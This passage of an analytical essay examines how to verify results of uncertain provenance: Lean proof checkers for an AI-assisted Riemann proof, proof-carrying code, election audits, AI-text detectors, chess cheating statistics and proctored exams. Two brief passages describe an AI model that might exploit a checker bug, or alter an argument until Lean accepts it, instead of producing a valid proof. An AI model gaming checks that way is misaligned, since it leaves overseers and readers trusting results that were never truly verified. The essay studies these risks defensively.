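One way to rule out such bugs is to prove that the checker is sound. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a contradiction. Claude wrote both the checker and that proof, under close supervision by Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. Con-leche was later one of the checkers that accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Sutherland and Rubinstein both used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to run their checks. So Claude helped to find the theorem, wrote one of its checkers and operated the others. That would be a problem for an ordinary certificate, but it matters less here because anyone can download the exported proof and run nanoda, a checker written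 by the programmer Chris Bailey.

AI also adds a new reason to worry about bugs in the checker, because a model told to prove something might find it easier to exploit a bug than to write a valid proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) considers this risk theoretical so far. He hasn't seen an agent try it without being explicitly asked.

Every proof also rests on axioms. The Riemann proof uses Lean's three standard ones. One treats two statements as equal if each implies the other, another allows a proof to pick an element from any collection that isn't empty, and the last lets mathematicians treat related objects as equal. An author can also leave a gap in a Lean proof by writing "sorry", but the gap then appears in the list of axioms, which is why checkers print the list. The soundness proof for con-leche assumes that set theory is consistent. No checker can remove that kind of assumption,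 but almost all of modern mathematics depends on it too.

A more practical worry is whether the formal statement matches the intended one. The Xena Project, a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). It defines Fermat's Last Theorem as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. The statement is false, though it looks right, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will compile the statement without an error, but it won't accept a proof of it.

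An expert can spot that mistake in seconds, but some statements take far longer to read. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite symmetries. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the theorem means, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's code proves the theorem, since badly wrong definitions would probably make the theorem false. But a proof doesn't reveal a mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove.

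A formal proof may also differ from the written proof it is supposed to verify. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that an AI translating a paper into Lean can change the argument until it compiles, leaving errors in the paper undetected. They say this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Such a mismatch doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true, as long as the formal statement is right. But a student who learns the argument from the paper could learn a wrong one.

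Someone has to trust the computer that runs the check. Lean's reference manual warns that merely building a library from a determined attacker can compromise the machine, which makes any later check meaningless. The manual distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from attempts to mislead. For attempts to mislead, it recommends external checkers and a tool called Comparator. According to its page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, the reader gives Comparator a trusted file with the statement, an untrusted file with the proof and a list of permitted axioms. The reader therefore decides what must be proved and which axioms the proof may use.

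Large proofs are harder to check on one's own machine. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic lent a bigger one. Nothing suggests a problem with the loan, but a sceptic would prefer a computer that Anthropic doesn't own. The Riemann proof is easier to check independently because Sutherland published instructions for checking the exported file on any machine with about 100 gigabytes of memory.

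### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems. OpenAI said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was including Lean versions of many of the proofs and would add more. About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, quotes a warning from the release notes that some of the results without Lean code "could have issues".

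OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper, and the other two depended on the same construction. None of the three had Lean code. A referee can easily miss a sign error, but Lean's kernel would have rejected the step if the proof had been written in Lean.

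The papers with code still need reading. Xena counts 290 theorems that come with Lean code, and in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper reports a proof of Lech's conjecture, which algebraists had been trying to settle since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had supplied the code alongside the papers without claiming that it proved these main results, but a hurried reader could easily assume that a computer had checked them. As of mid-November, nobody had systematically gone through the release to compare the statements in the papers with those in the code and rerun the code.

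### Programs that come with a proof

George Necula applied the same idea to software in his 1997 paper *Proof-Carrying Code*. Suppose an operating system lets outsiders install small programs that sort network traffic. These programs run fastest with direct access to memory, but a faulty or malicious one could then read or overwrite anything.

In Necula's scheme, the computer's owner, called the host, first publishes a safety policy, for instance that a program may read the incoming data but not write outside its own workspace. When a program arrives, the host derives from its code a logical statement that holds only if the program obeys the policy. If the program reads item i from a list of length L, part of that statement is that 0 ≤ i < L. The program's author must supply a proof of the whole statement, which may be hard to find. The host runs a simple checker on the proof before running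 the program.

If an attacker alters the program on its way to the host, the host derives a new statement from the altered code and checks the old proof against it. The host refuses the program if the proof no longer fits. If the proof does fit, the altered program is still safe.

A digital signature shows the host only who vouches for the program, and an honest company can sign a program with a serious bug. Necula's proof rules out the bugs that the policy covers, even in anonymous code. It doesn't show that the program is useful, or that it is safe in ways the policy doesn't cover. The host also has to trust its own checker and the software that derives the statement to be proved. As with Comparator, the party at risk decides what the other side must prove.

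### Counting paper instead of certifying machines

Election results, like most results that matter, don't come with a complete proof. Officials can have a laboratory certify a voting machine, but it's hard to show that the machine runs the same software on election day, or that the laboratory found every bug. In 2006, Ronald Rivest and John Wack proposed a different requirement called software independence. A voting system is software-independent if an undetected change or error in its software can't cause an undetectable change in the outcome. A touchscreen machine that keeps no paper record doesn't meet this requirement, but a scanner that reads paper ballots can, because people can count the ballots themselves.

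Paper ballots help only if somebody goes back and checks them. A risk-limiting audit can do this without counting every ballot. Officials draw ballots at random and keep drawing until the sample strongly supports the reported winner. If it never does, they count every ballot by hand. The risk limit is the greatest chance that the audit will miss a wrong result.

Mark Lindeman, Philip Stark and Vincent Yates published a simple version called BRAVO in 2012. Suppose the machines report that the winner of a two-candidate race got 60% of the vote. The auditors start with the number 1. Each ballot they draw for the reported winner multiplies it by 1.2, which is 0.60/0.50, and each ballot for the loser multiplies it by 0.8, which is 0.40/0.50. For a risk limit of 10%, they stop when the number reaches 10. A sample of 115 ballots that splits 69 to 46 gives

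1.2⁶⁹ × 0.8⁴⁶ ≈ 10.1

so the auditors can stop there.

The rule works because the number is unlikely to reach ten if the report is wrong. If the race was really a tie, the next ballot is equally likely to multiply the number by 1.2 or by 0.8, an average of 1. The auditors are then like a gambler who starts a fair game with one dollar and has at most a one in ten chance of ever reaching ten dollars. If the reported winner actually lost, the chance is even smaller.

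The sample depends far more on how close the race was than on how many people voted:

| Winner's reported share | Ballots needed if the sample matches the report |
|---|---|
| 70% | about 30 |
| 60% | about 115 |
| 55% | about 460 |
| 51% | about 11,500 |

Lindeman, Stark and Yates looked at 255 state-level presidential contests between 1992 and 2008 and found that the median expected sample was only 307 ballots. But the method loses most of its advantage in a very close race. After the 2020 presidential election in Georgia, a sample would have had to include several hundred thousand ballots, and officials instead counted all of the roughly five million by hand. They found several thousand ballots that four counties had left out of the first count. Joe Biden's lead fell from about 14,000 to 12,300 votes, and the count confirmed that he had won.

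The usual reply is that an audit checks the machines against the paper ballots, so somebody must also check the ballots. If someone swaps the ballots before the audit, auditors who follow their rules correctly will confirm the wrong winner. Stark and David Wagner therefore argued in *Evidence-Based Elections* (2012) that officials should first establish that they have kept the ballots secure and accounted for all of them.

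A paper ballot can also be wrong when it is printed. Most of Georgia's in-person voters in 2020 chose candidates on a screen, and a machine printed their ballots. Andrew Appel, Richard DeMillo and Stark argue that such a printout is good evidence of a vote only if the voter reads it. Matthew Bernhard and colleagues ran a mock election at public libraries in Ann Arbor, Michigan, in which the machines changed one vote on each printout. Only 6.6% of participants, unprompted, told a poll worker that something was wrong.

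So an audit of the output still depends on how it was produced, because the ballots must be the ones voters cast and must record what those voters meant. Members of rival parties can at least watch each other guard boxes of paper, whereas hardly any of them could inspect a machine's software.

### The author of a correct proof

On the day Alpöge released his proof, the mathematician Ravi Vakil (2026) posted a draft by Alessandro Masullo in *Hurried Announcement*. The draft proposed a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends the Riemann hypothesis to a family of related functions. Vakil described the work as "all human, with no AI". The mathematician Brian Conrad had been examining it for months and giving Masullo feedback.

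Readers can check Masullo's mathematics, but they have to rely on people who knew how he worked to confirm that he didn't use AI. If someone formalized his argument in Lean, the kernel would check it the same way whether a human or a machine had produced the proof. No one can tell from Alpöge's 17 million lines how he and Claude divided the work, either. To find out what a model can do alone, an examiner has to control the conditions in which it works, as tests such as First Proof are meant to do.

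## Reading a text for signs of who wrote it

Teachers who didn't watch a student write an essay sometimes run it through an AI-text detector, a program that estimates from the finished text whether a language model wrote it. Schnell's argument implies that the text alone can't settle this for certain, because it is a question about the essay's history. But an essay contains hundreds of word choices, and people and models tend to make them differently, so a detector can still be right most of the time.

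### How a detector scores a text

Many detectors rely on the fact that language models favour likely words. A model works by assigning a probability to every word that could come next. The detector runs a model of its own over the essay and notes how probable each of the writer's words was, given the words before it. If the n words had probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the essay's perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

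If a language model gave every word in an essay a one in 20 chance, the essay would have a perplexity of 20. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) also describes burstiness, which is how much the sentences vary in length and structure. Both tend to be low in AI text.

In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) sort detectors into three families. The first uses simple statistics of this kind. The second, called zero-shot, combines the probabilities in more elaborate ways, for instance by comparing those from two different models. The third consists of classifiers, which are neural networks that developers train on a large collection of texts labelled "human" or "AI" until they can tell the two apart. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tested three commercial detectors in 2026, GPTZero relies on perplexity and burstiness,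 while Pangram and Originality.ai are classifiers.

All of these methods produce a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a text counts as AI-written. A higher threshold flags fewer human-written texts by mistake but misses more AI-written ones.

### A score the accused can't check

Plagiarism software shows the teacher a source. The accused student can open the same source, compare the sentences, and point out that she cited it or that the phrase is common. Markus Goldbach, who spent a decade building such software, writes that a matched sentence and a publication date held up in a hearing. Goldbach (2026), in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper*, says that an AI detector produces a number but can't show why it flagged the text. His company now sells software that documents the writing process, so he profits if universities give up on detectors.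 But Chambers and Kelley, who have no such product, also say that a detector can't provide evidence, so nobody can cross-check its result.

A student whose essay scores 0.97 on one detector can run it through another, which may give a different result, or look for evidence outside the essay, such as dated drafts. She can't trace the score to a particular sentence because it isn't based on any single one.

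Details unrelated to the writing can also change a verdict. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, studied 7,462 applications to an American master's program in public policy. Before their main analysis, they stripped headers, essay questions and stray formatting from the files. This changed the label on 1,015 essays, 865 of them from AI to non-AI. An applicant flagged because of a header would have had no way to know.

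### From 61% to less than 1%

The best-known evidence against detectors comes from *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on essays that people had written for TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language. According to Liang's thesis, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), the 91 essays came from a Chinese educational forum, and the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of them on average. All seven detectors flagged the same 18 essays, and 89 were flagged by at least one. The same detectors were almost always right on 88 essays by American eighth-graders.

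The likely cause was low perplexity. People writing in a second language tend to choose common words, and so do language models. The 18 essays that every detector flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the rest. When the researchers simplified the vocabulary of the American essays, the detectors wrongly flagged many more of them.

Debora Weber-Wulff and colleagues tested 14 tools in *Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text* (2023). None was more than 80% accurate, and none caught every AI text that someone had edited or paraphrased.

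Critics still rely on these results. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026), a paper from November, cites both studies to argue that detection is unreliable, and Goldbach repeats the 61%. But detectors have changed a lot since 2023, and the best of them do much better in newer tests.

The strongest of these results comes from *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025) by Jabarian and Imas, two economists who report no financial ties to the companies whose detectors they tested. They collected 1,992 passages that people had written before 2020, from restaurant reviews to novels, and had four AI models write matching ones. With the threshold at 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the human passages and missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of the AI ones, depending on the model. GPTZero flagged 0.7% of the human passages and missed at most 2.9% of the AI ones. Originality.ai flagged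 0.1% of the human passages but missed 37% of those by Claude Opus 4.

Jabarian and Imas also suggest how a school could choose between detectors. The school sets a "policy cap", the highest false positive rate it will accept. It adjusts each detector's threshold to meet the cap and compares how much AI text each one misses. Pangram was the only detector that met a cap of 0.5% and still caught nearly all the AI text.

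Other recent tests had similar results on human writing. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) found no false positives among abstracts of papers from 2013 to 2015. Isley and colleagues could measure false positives because three of the six admissions cycles they studied had deadlines before AI-written essays were plausible.

| Test | Human texts | Flagged by GPTZero | Flagged by Pangram |
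|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | 1,992 passages from before 2020 | 0.7% | 0% |
| Isley and colleagues | Applications from 2020 to 2022, with at least five essays each | 0.8% of applicants | 0.3% of applicants |
| Karr and colleagues | 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015 | 0% | 0% |
| Epoch AI | 495 passages by 99 established writers | 0% | 0% |

The admissions study is the most relevant to the 2023 finding, because about half of the applicants came from abroad. It found no sign of a higher false positive rate for international applicants or for those who had submitted TOEFL scores. But these people were applying to a competitive graduate program, and their English was probably better than many students'.

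As with the sample of tablets, a detector that makes no errors in a test can still make rare ones. A detector with a true false positive rate of 0.6% would have about a 5% chance of getting through 495 independent human passages without an error. Pangram, which sells a detector, claims in *Myths and Misconceptions about AI Detection* that its false positive rate is one in 10,000. Confirming that rate with the same confidence would take about 30,000 human texts without an error.

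A less carefully chosen detector can perform very badly. Park and colleagues tested 13 publicly available detectors, none of them the commercial ones above, on manuscripts that non-native speakers had sent to an editing company. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, false positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. They also compared each manuscript with a version corrected by a human editor. The corrections raised one detector's false positive rate from 25% to 32% and lowered another's from 17% to 8%, although the author and the content were the same. One of the researchers works for the editing company, but it isn't obvious how the company would gain from such a mixed result.

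A false positive rate also depends on the kind of text. In 2019, OpenAI released a detector for text from its GPT-2 model. Versions of it flagged 1.7% of the Reddit posts that Chambers and Kelley collected, 93% of the manuscripts from the editing company, and 95% of the human passages in Jabarian and Imas. Chambers and Kelley tested for bias against autistic writers and found a small one. The detector flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of the others. Current detectors may or may not share this bias, which is a reason to run the same test on them.

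### How many flagged students are innocent

The chance that a flagged student cheated depends on both the detector's error rates and how many students used AI. Suppose a school checks 1,000 essays with a detector that catches 90% of AI texts and wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones.

| | 20% of essays are AI-written | 2% of essays are AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| AI essays flagged | 180 of 200 | 18 of 20 |
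| Human essays flagged | 40 of 800 | 49 of 980 |
| All flagged essays | 220 | 67 |
| Share of flagged essays that are innocent | 18% | 73% |

Both columns use the same detector. Most of the accusations in the second column are false because there are so many honest students that the 5% who are wrongly flagged outnumber all the students who cheated. If the false positive rate were 0.5%, the policy cap given above, about 5 of the 23 essays flagged in the second column would have been written by honest students.

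When AI use is common, a detector's flag is more likely to be correct. GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 56% of the applicants in Isley and colleagues' 2025 cycle, although the program forbade AI. If its false positive rate was still around 0.8% of applicants, fewer than two in a hundred of those it flagged had not used AI. A teacher usually doesn't know whether AI use is common among her students, which is what she hoped to learn from the detector.

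Students also write more than one essay. In the 2022 cycle, GPTZero flagged 0.3% of essays but 1.4% of applicants, since each applicant had submitted several. At 0.3% an essay, a student who hands in 40 essays over a degree has an 11% chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are independent. They probably aren't, because a student whose natural style resembles a model's may get flagged repeatedly, and a second flag would look like confirmation of the first.

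Even without detectors, readers still guess whether AI wrote a text. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge up to 100 essays each. Given one essay that GPTZero had labelled human and one it had labelled AI, the officers would have rated the second as more likely to be AI about 70% of the time. They also gave lower marks to essays they suspected. The program had never screened essays with software, yet in the 2023 and 2024 cycles each AI-written essay was associated with a drop of about 1.5 percentage points in an applicant's chance of admission, after the researchers adjusted for other differences. A student flagged by software can at least ask for the detector's error rate, but an applicant whom a reader wrongly suspects may never hear about it.

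### Essays that a person and a model both wrote

The favourable tests mostly compare text that is entirely human with text that is entirely AI. Many real essays mix the two, as when a student writes a draft and a model polishes it. Whether such an essay counts as "AI-written" depends on whether the school cares about the ideas or the prose.

Karr and colleagues tested this case with 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, about half from 2013 to 2015 and half from 2023 to 2025. An AI model polished each abstract and also wrote a new one from the body of the paper. Pangram flagged 97% of the new abstracts and GPTZero about 85%. Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of the polished versions and GPTZero 38% to 49%, depending on the period. So a student who used AI only to polish her prose could easily get the same verdict as one who had it write everything.

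The researchers call the polishing light and conclude that detectors penalize acceptable help. Their experiment doesn't quite support that, because they asked the model to improve the prose, make it sound more human and change at least something. That is more than correcting grammar, and many teachers would forbid it. The detectors also arguably worked, since a model had rewritten those sentences. But a teacher can't tell from a score whether the student or the model supplied the ideas.

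Pangram also flagged 15% of the original abstracts from 2023 to 2025, and GPTZero flagged 9%. Nobody knows how many of those authors had used AI. Pangram's rate was 2% in chemistry and 27% in theology, and Karr and colleagues take this difference as a sign that detectors treat fields unevenly. They found that abstracts with long words and academic vocabulary tended to score higher. But the same detectors flagged none of the theology abstracts from a decade earlier, which presumably used similar vocabulary. More AI use among recent authors seems the likelier explanation for most of the flags.

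Some detectors have a third label, "mixed", for text written by both a person and a model. This label is less reliable than the others. When Isley and colleagues counted "mixed" essays as AI, the share of pre-ChatGPT applicants wrongly flagged rose to between 3% and 12%, depending on the detector, the year and the settings. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) cites research in which detectors did poorly on documents where a person and a model took turns or the person edited the model's sentences. It concludes that measuring the AI's share of such a document is extremely difficult. Jabarian and Imas also acknowledge that uses of AI a school might encourage, such as correcting grammar, may be hard to distinguish from other uses.

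People who want to hide their use of AI can make detection harder. In Epoch AI's test, the three detectors caught nearly all the AI text written from a plain request, but missed 10% to 18% when the model imitated a particular author. Companies also sell tools that rewrite AI text so that detectors miss it. Jabarian and Imas found that one such tool had little effect on Pangram but made GPTZero miss about half or more of the AI text. When Karr and colleagues later tried a different tool, both detectors flagged fewer than 4% of the AI texts. They didn't check whether the rewritten abstracts still made scientific sense.

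A student who openly polishes her own draft may run a greater risk of being flagged than one who hides her use of an AI draft. Some companies sell tools for both detection and evasion. Constantin (2026), in *AI cheating tools are winning. Detection isn't the point*, reports that Grammarly offers teachers a tool for checking authorship and writers a tool that rewrites phrases a detector might flag. The head of education at Superhuman, which owns Grammarly, called the race between detection and evasion "ultimately, a dead end".

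Karr and colleagues recommend that schools treat a detector's flag as weak evidence and look at drafts, disclosed AI use and the student's explanation before punishing anyone. This seems right even if the detector has very few false positives, because the school still has to find out what the AI did.

### Matching the engine at chess

Chess officials have a similar problem and much better data. Chess programs, called engines, play far better than any human, so a player who secretly uses one will tend to make its moves. Officials can compare a player's moves with the engine's, and they know from the player's rating how well that person normally plays.

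Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist and chess master at the University at Buffalo, developed the only statistical method that FIDE, the international chess federation, has approved. Regan (2025), in *Prof. Regan's statistical system*, compares finding the engine's preferred move to a coin landing heads. A player rated about 2100, a strong amateur, matches the engine on about 50 moves in 100, with a standard deviation of 5. The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which a player beats the expectation:

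z = (matches − 50) / 5

A player like this who matches 65 times has a z-score of 3, and one who matches 75 times has a z-score of 5. The expected number rises only from 39 for a player rated 1400 to 61 for one rated 2800, which is about as high as ratings go.

This coin-flip version is only for screening. About one honest performance in 750 would reach 65 on its scale, so Regan expects one or two such scores at a very large event. Prize-giving events produce nearly 100,000 individual results a year, and even higher scores occur. In 2023 a player rated in the 1400s reached 75, but won only four points from nine games. When a screening score looks suspicious, officials can ask for a full test. This takes hours per game and estimates how likely a player of that strength was to find each move in the positions that arose. Most often, the positions turn out to have had unusually obvious best moves,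 and the player's score falls. According to the slides of his talk *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection*, Regan validated the model on millions of randomised trials with artificial players.

Under FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024), a z-score above 5.00 in over-the-board chess, where the players sit in the same room, creates a presumption of cheating even without other evidence. An honest player would reach that score about once in 3.5 million performances. For online chess the threshold is 4.25, which an honest player would reach about once in 90,000. If there is other evidence, a score of 2.50 or more can support it.

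The thresholds differ because the base rates of cheating differ. Regan puts cheating at about one player in 10,000 in person and about one in 50 online. If every cheat scored above 4.25, then 90,000 in-person performances would put nine cheats above that line for each honest player above it, which is weak grounds for ending someone's career. The same number of online performances would put 1,800 cheats above it for each honest player. FIDE's estimate for online play is more cautious, at about 1,000 to 1.

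By this standard, schools that act on a detector's score alone accept weak evidence. A false positive rate of 5% corresponds to a z-score of about 1.6, which Regan would call completely normal. Even 0.5% corresponds to about 2.6, barely enough for FIDE to use as supporting evidence. Schools don't need odds of one in 3.5 million, because AI use is far more common among students than cheating is among chess players in a tournament hall. But they rarely know how common AI use is in a particular class.

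Anyone can run an engine on a chess game and see which moves match, which gives an accused player an advantage over an accused student. But the player is worse off in having to meet FIDE's burden of proof, which above the threshold requires the player to somehow show that nobody helped.

Such high thresholds also let some cheats through. A player who gets help on only a few moves will hardly change the total, so a normal score can't clear anyone. In 2022 the world champion, Magnus Carlsen, cast suspicion on Hans Niemann after losing to him at a tournament in St. Louis. The organisers asked Regan to analyse Niemann's recent games. Time reports that Regan found the games within the expected range for a player of Niemann's rating, but that he was not exonerating him.

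Organisers therefore try to stop players from getting help during games. FIDE's *Fair Play Protection Measures* (2024) set three levels of protection. At the highest, which covers world championships, organisers must plan for random checks and checks after games, store players' electronic devices and send all the games for statistical screening. The approved equipment includes metal detectors, thermal cameras and scanners for hidden electronics. Under the European Chess Union's *European Anti-cheating rules*, players at major championships can't bring their own pens or watches, and the internet broadcast runs 15 minutes late, so an accomplice following the game online with an engine sees each position too late to be of much help.

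Officials can use statistics to decide where to look. At the 2025 World Cup, according to The Bridge, officials watched a player more closely if the software rated the moves far above the player's usual level. If a search then finds a phone, officials have physical evidence and don't need a z-score of 5.

Some people in chess think the searches have gone too far. Pein, in *Malcolm Pein on Unfair Play*, accepts delayed broadcasts but objects that there have been hardly any cases of cheating at FIDE events. The small number of cases could mean that the measures are unnecessary or that they work. Regan estimates that cheating is about 200 times as common online, where officials can't search the player. This suggests that the measures do some good, though people may also cheat more readily at home because they have less to lose.

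## Supervised examinations and recorded writing

Universities that hold exams in a hall, like chess officials who search players before a game, try to make help hard to get rather than work out from the answers or moves whether someone had it. An exam result is useful to an employer only if the right person sat the exam, had the same time as everyone else, used only the permitted materials and worked alone. A proctor can vouch for these conditions by checking identity cards at the door, keeping time, looking at the desks and watching the room.

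A supervised exam both certifies how the work was produced and inspects the result. The proctor certifies the conditions but doesn't judge the answers, which are marked by an examiner who may never see the candidate.

Remote proctoring is an attempt to supervise exams from a distance. *Examining the Examiners* (2021), a study of students' views of it, describes software that candidates install on their own computers to help confirm their identity, monitor their behaviour and keep them away from forbidden resources. But the examiner no longer controls the room. Staff in a test centre can arrange the desks, search the candidates and supply the computers, whereas at home the candidate arranges everything and the proctor sees only what the camera faces. Some teachers rely instead on a drafting record, a log of how a document grew as the student typed it, which covers even less than the camera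 does.

| Condition | Exam room | Camera at home | Drafting record |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right person did the work | Staff compare a face with an identity card | The candidate shows a card to the camera | Someone logged in to the student's account |
| She had the set time | Staff hand out and collect the papers | The software opens and closes the test | The log gives the time of each edit |
| She used only permitted materials | Staff inspect the desk | The proctor sees part of the room and some of what the computer is doing | The log covers nothing outside the document |
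| Nobody helped her | Staff watch and listen to the whole room | The proctor sees and hears what the camera and microphone pick up | The log may show pasted text or odd typing |

Proctors can miss cheating in exam rooms too. *An Ivy League professor suspected AI cheating* (Svrluga, 2026) mentions eyeglasses and calculators with built-in AI, which a proctor could easily mistake for ordinary ones. A proctor also cannot tell whether someone leaked the questions before the exam.

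### A take-home exam at Brown

In spring 2026 the economist Roberto Serrano for the first time let students in his welfare economics course at Brown University take a midterm at home. A gunman had killed two students and wounded nine others at Brown in December, and some students were still afraid to sit in a classroom. The exam was closed-book and all the students signed a pledge, but only they could vouch that they had kept their books closed.

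*'Humanity has chosen to become idiots'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the 86 students in Serrano's class at Brown averaged 96 out of 100 on the midterm, and 40 had perfect scores. The average in earlier years had ranged from 65 to 80, and Serrano had made this exam harder than usual. He told the class that the final would be in person, and that the midterm would count only if the two sets of marks looked roughly alike. Slashdot's *Brown Professor Suspects Majority of His Class Used AI To Cheat* (2026) quotes an Inside Higher Ed report that 18 students then dropped the course and nine more didn't take the final. The 59 who took it averaged about 48, and 19 failed. The average on the final had never before fallen below 65.

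Marks might have dropped for several innocent reasons. The final was a different exam and presumably covered material that the midterm didn't. Students had three hours in a room instead of working at home, and some may still have been frightened of being there. But Serrano's earlier classes had also moved from a midterm to a different final, and none had done nearly this badly.

Selection can't explain the drop. Although 27 other students had left, the remaining 59 must have averaged about 94 on the midterm even if everyone who left had scored 100. Of the 40 students with perfect scores, 22 didn't take the final, compared with five of the other 46. A student who had earned a perfect score honestly would have had less reason than most to avoid a second exam.

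Svrluga reports that enrolment was about three times the usual level, and Serrano wonders whether students signed up because the syllabus promised take-home exams. If so, the class was unusually likely to contain students who wanted to cheat or were weak at the subject, and its results are weak evidence about Brown students in general. But a weak class should also have done badly on a hard midterm.

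Serrano found further evidence in the answers. One question had a short, direct proof, but ChatGPT gave a convoluted proof by contradiction, and so did many students. The Brown Daily Herald's *After AI cheating concerns, economics professors see in-person exams as a path* adds that students who often studied together handed in "absolutely identical" exams, with points lost on the same questions. Some of the cheating may therefore have been copying between friends. The evidence that many students broke the rules is very strong, but it doesn't show how many used AI or how many copied.

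It is also weaker evidence against any one student. The Decoder's *Grades dropped from 96 to 48 percent* reports that administrators told Serrano to report each case individually, which he called ridiculous. Brown replied that an elected, faculty-led committee investigates reported violations, as it has for decades. Both positions make sense. A disciplinary committee has to decide whether a particular person cheated, and a student may have found the convoluted proof alone. Serrano only had to decide whether the midterm measured anything, so he could void it and weight the final at 80% without accusing anyone. The highest mark on the final was 95, from a student who had also scored 95 on the midterm at home, but nobody could have known in March that the first mark was accurate.

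In May, Princeton's faculty voted to end 133 years of unsupervised exams under an honour code and to put proctors in every exam room from July 2026.

### Comparing supervised and unsupervised marks

The gap between supervised and unsupervised marks predates chatbots. *Examining the Examiners* cites a study by Daffin and Jones in which students generally scored 10–20% higher on online psychology exams without proctoring software, and a study by Goedl and Malla that found a similar result. It also warns that research on cheating in online exams has sometimes produced contradictory findings.

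AI seems to have widened the gap. The Decoder describes a University of California, Berkeley study of more than 500,000 grades at a large research university in Texas. After ChatGPT's release, the share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points in courses heavy on writing and programming, with the increase concentrated in unsupervised homework. Comparing courses at one university helps separate AI's effect from other causes, because a general rise in student ability or more lenient marking should have raised grades in exam-based courses too.

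However, a gap doesn't always mean the homework was dishonest. A second study followed more than 26,000 pupils in central China over 30 months. Six months after pupils began using AI, their homework scores had risen by 18%, the time they spent on homework had fallen from 64 minutes to 45, and their exam scores had fallen by 20%. The most likely explanation is that they had learned less. Some of Serrano's students may likewise have done badly on the final because they had relied on AI all semester, not just for the midterm. Sylvia Kuo, who also teaches economics at Brown, told the student newspaper that her students' exam scores had fallen in the past year, although the content had stayed roughly the same for more than a decade.

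These comparisons make a good case for some kind of supervision, but they don't show whether a camera is enough. *Online proctored assessment during COVID-19* compares online and face-to-face proctoring in a Dutch economics programme. Widespread cheating online should have made marks depend less on students' own ability and preparation, but measures of both still predicted online marks well. A search for suspicious patterns in the grades also found no increase in cheating, though it could have missed a small number of careful cheats. The data also predate chatbots that could answer most exam questions.

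### Six students told to cheat

The most direct way to test a proctor is to have some people cheat and see who gets caught. *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio* (Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment of this kind at the University of Twente in the Netherlands. Thirty computer science students took a test monitored by Proctorio, a widely used system whose software flags suspicious behaviour for a person to check. The researchers asked six students to cheat in various ways and five others to behave nervously but answer honestly.

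The software didn't single out any of the six cheats, and a person who independently reviewed the data and footage caught only one. Motherboard reports that the software flagged some of the cheats for an irregularity, but it flagged honest students for the same one. It also flagged the sound from students in noisy places while missing conversations. The reviewer had trouble because the webcams didn't show students below the chest, and the video scans of their rooms were often blurry.

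Proctorio's spokesperson pointed to the small sample and referred Motherboard to three other studies. The objection about size is fair, because a system that catches 39% of cheats would still miss all six about one time in 20. These students also knew far more about computers than most candidates do. But even catching 39% of cheats would be a weak basis for certifying that nobody had help, especially for a professional licence that a candidate would go to some trouble to get.

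Bergmans and colleagues also found that most of the students expected such software to deter cheating, and the researchers compared it to a placebo. Deterrence is a real benefit, but it lasts only as long as students believe the software works. It may partly explain why the Dutch economics programme found so little cheating.

### Two testing bodies go back to the exam hall

The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), a global accounting body with about 500,000 students, began offering remote exams widely during the pandemic. Since March 2026 it has held its scheduled exams in test centres, except in countries without a test centre. Scottish Financial News' *ACCA abandons remote exams as AI cheating outpaces safeguards* reports that ACCA's chief executive, Helen Brand, described a "tipping point" at which the integrity of the qualification was at risk. She told the Financial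 Times that ACCA had worked intensively to secure the exams, but that cheating methods were advancing faster than the safeguards.

In its published explanation, ACCA cites "concerns around the ongoing security of remote exams" but gives no figures for cheating, so it is hard to say how bad the problem was. ACCA had little reason to exaggerate, since test centres are less convenient for its students and some complained about losing the remote option. Remote exams had made it easier for people with medical conditions or long journeys to take part. But the vast majority of ACCA's students were already choosing test centres, so the change affected ACCA less than it would have affected a body that relied on remote exams.

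Other accounting bodies have reacted differently. Kingsley Napley's *Accountancy regulators confront AI cheating in exams* (2026) reports that the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales still allows some online exams. The Association of Taxation Technicians has kept its online exams but requires webcam monitoring and explicitly bans AI tools.

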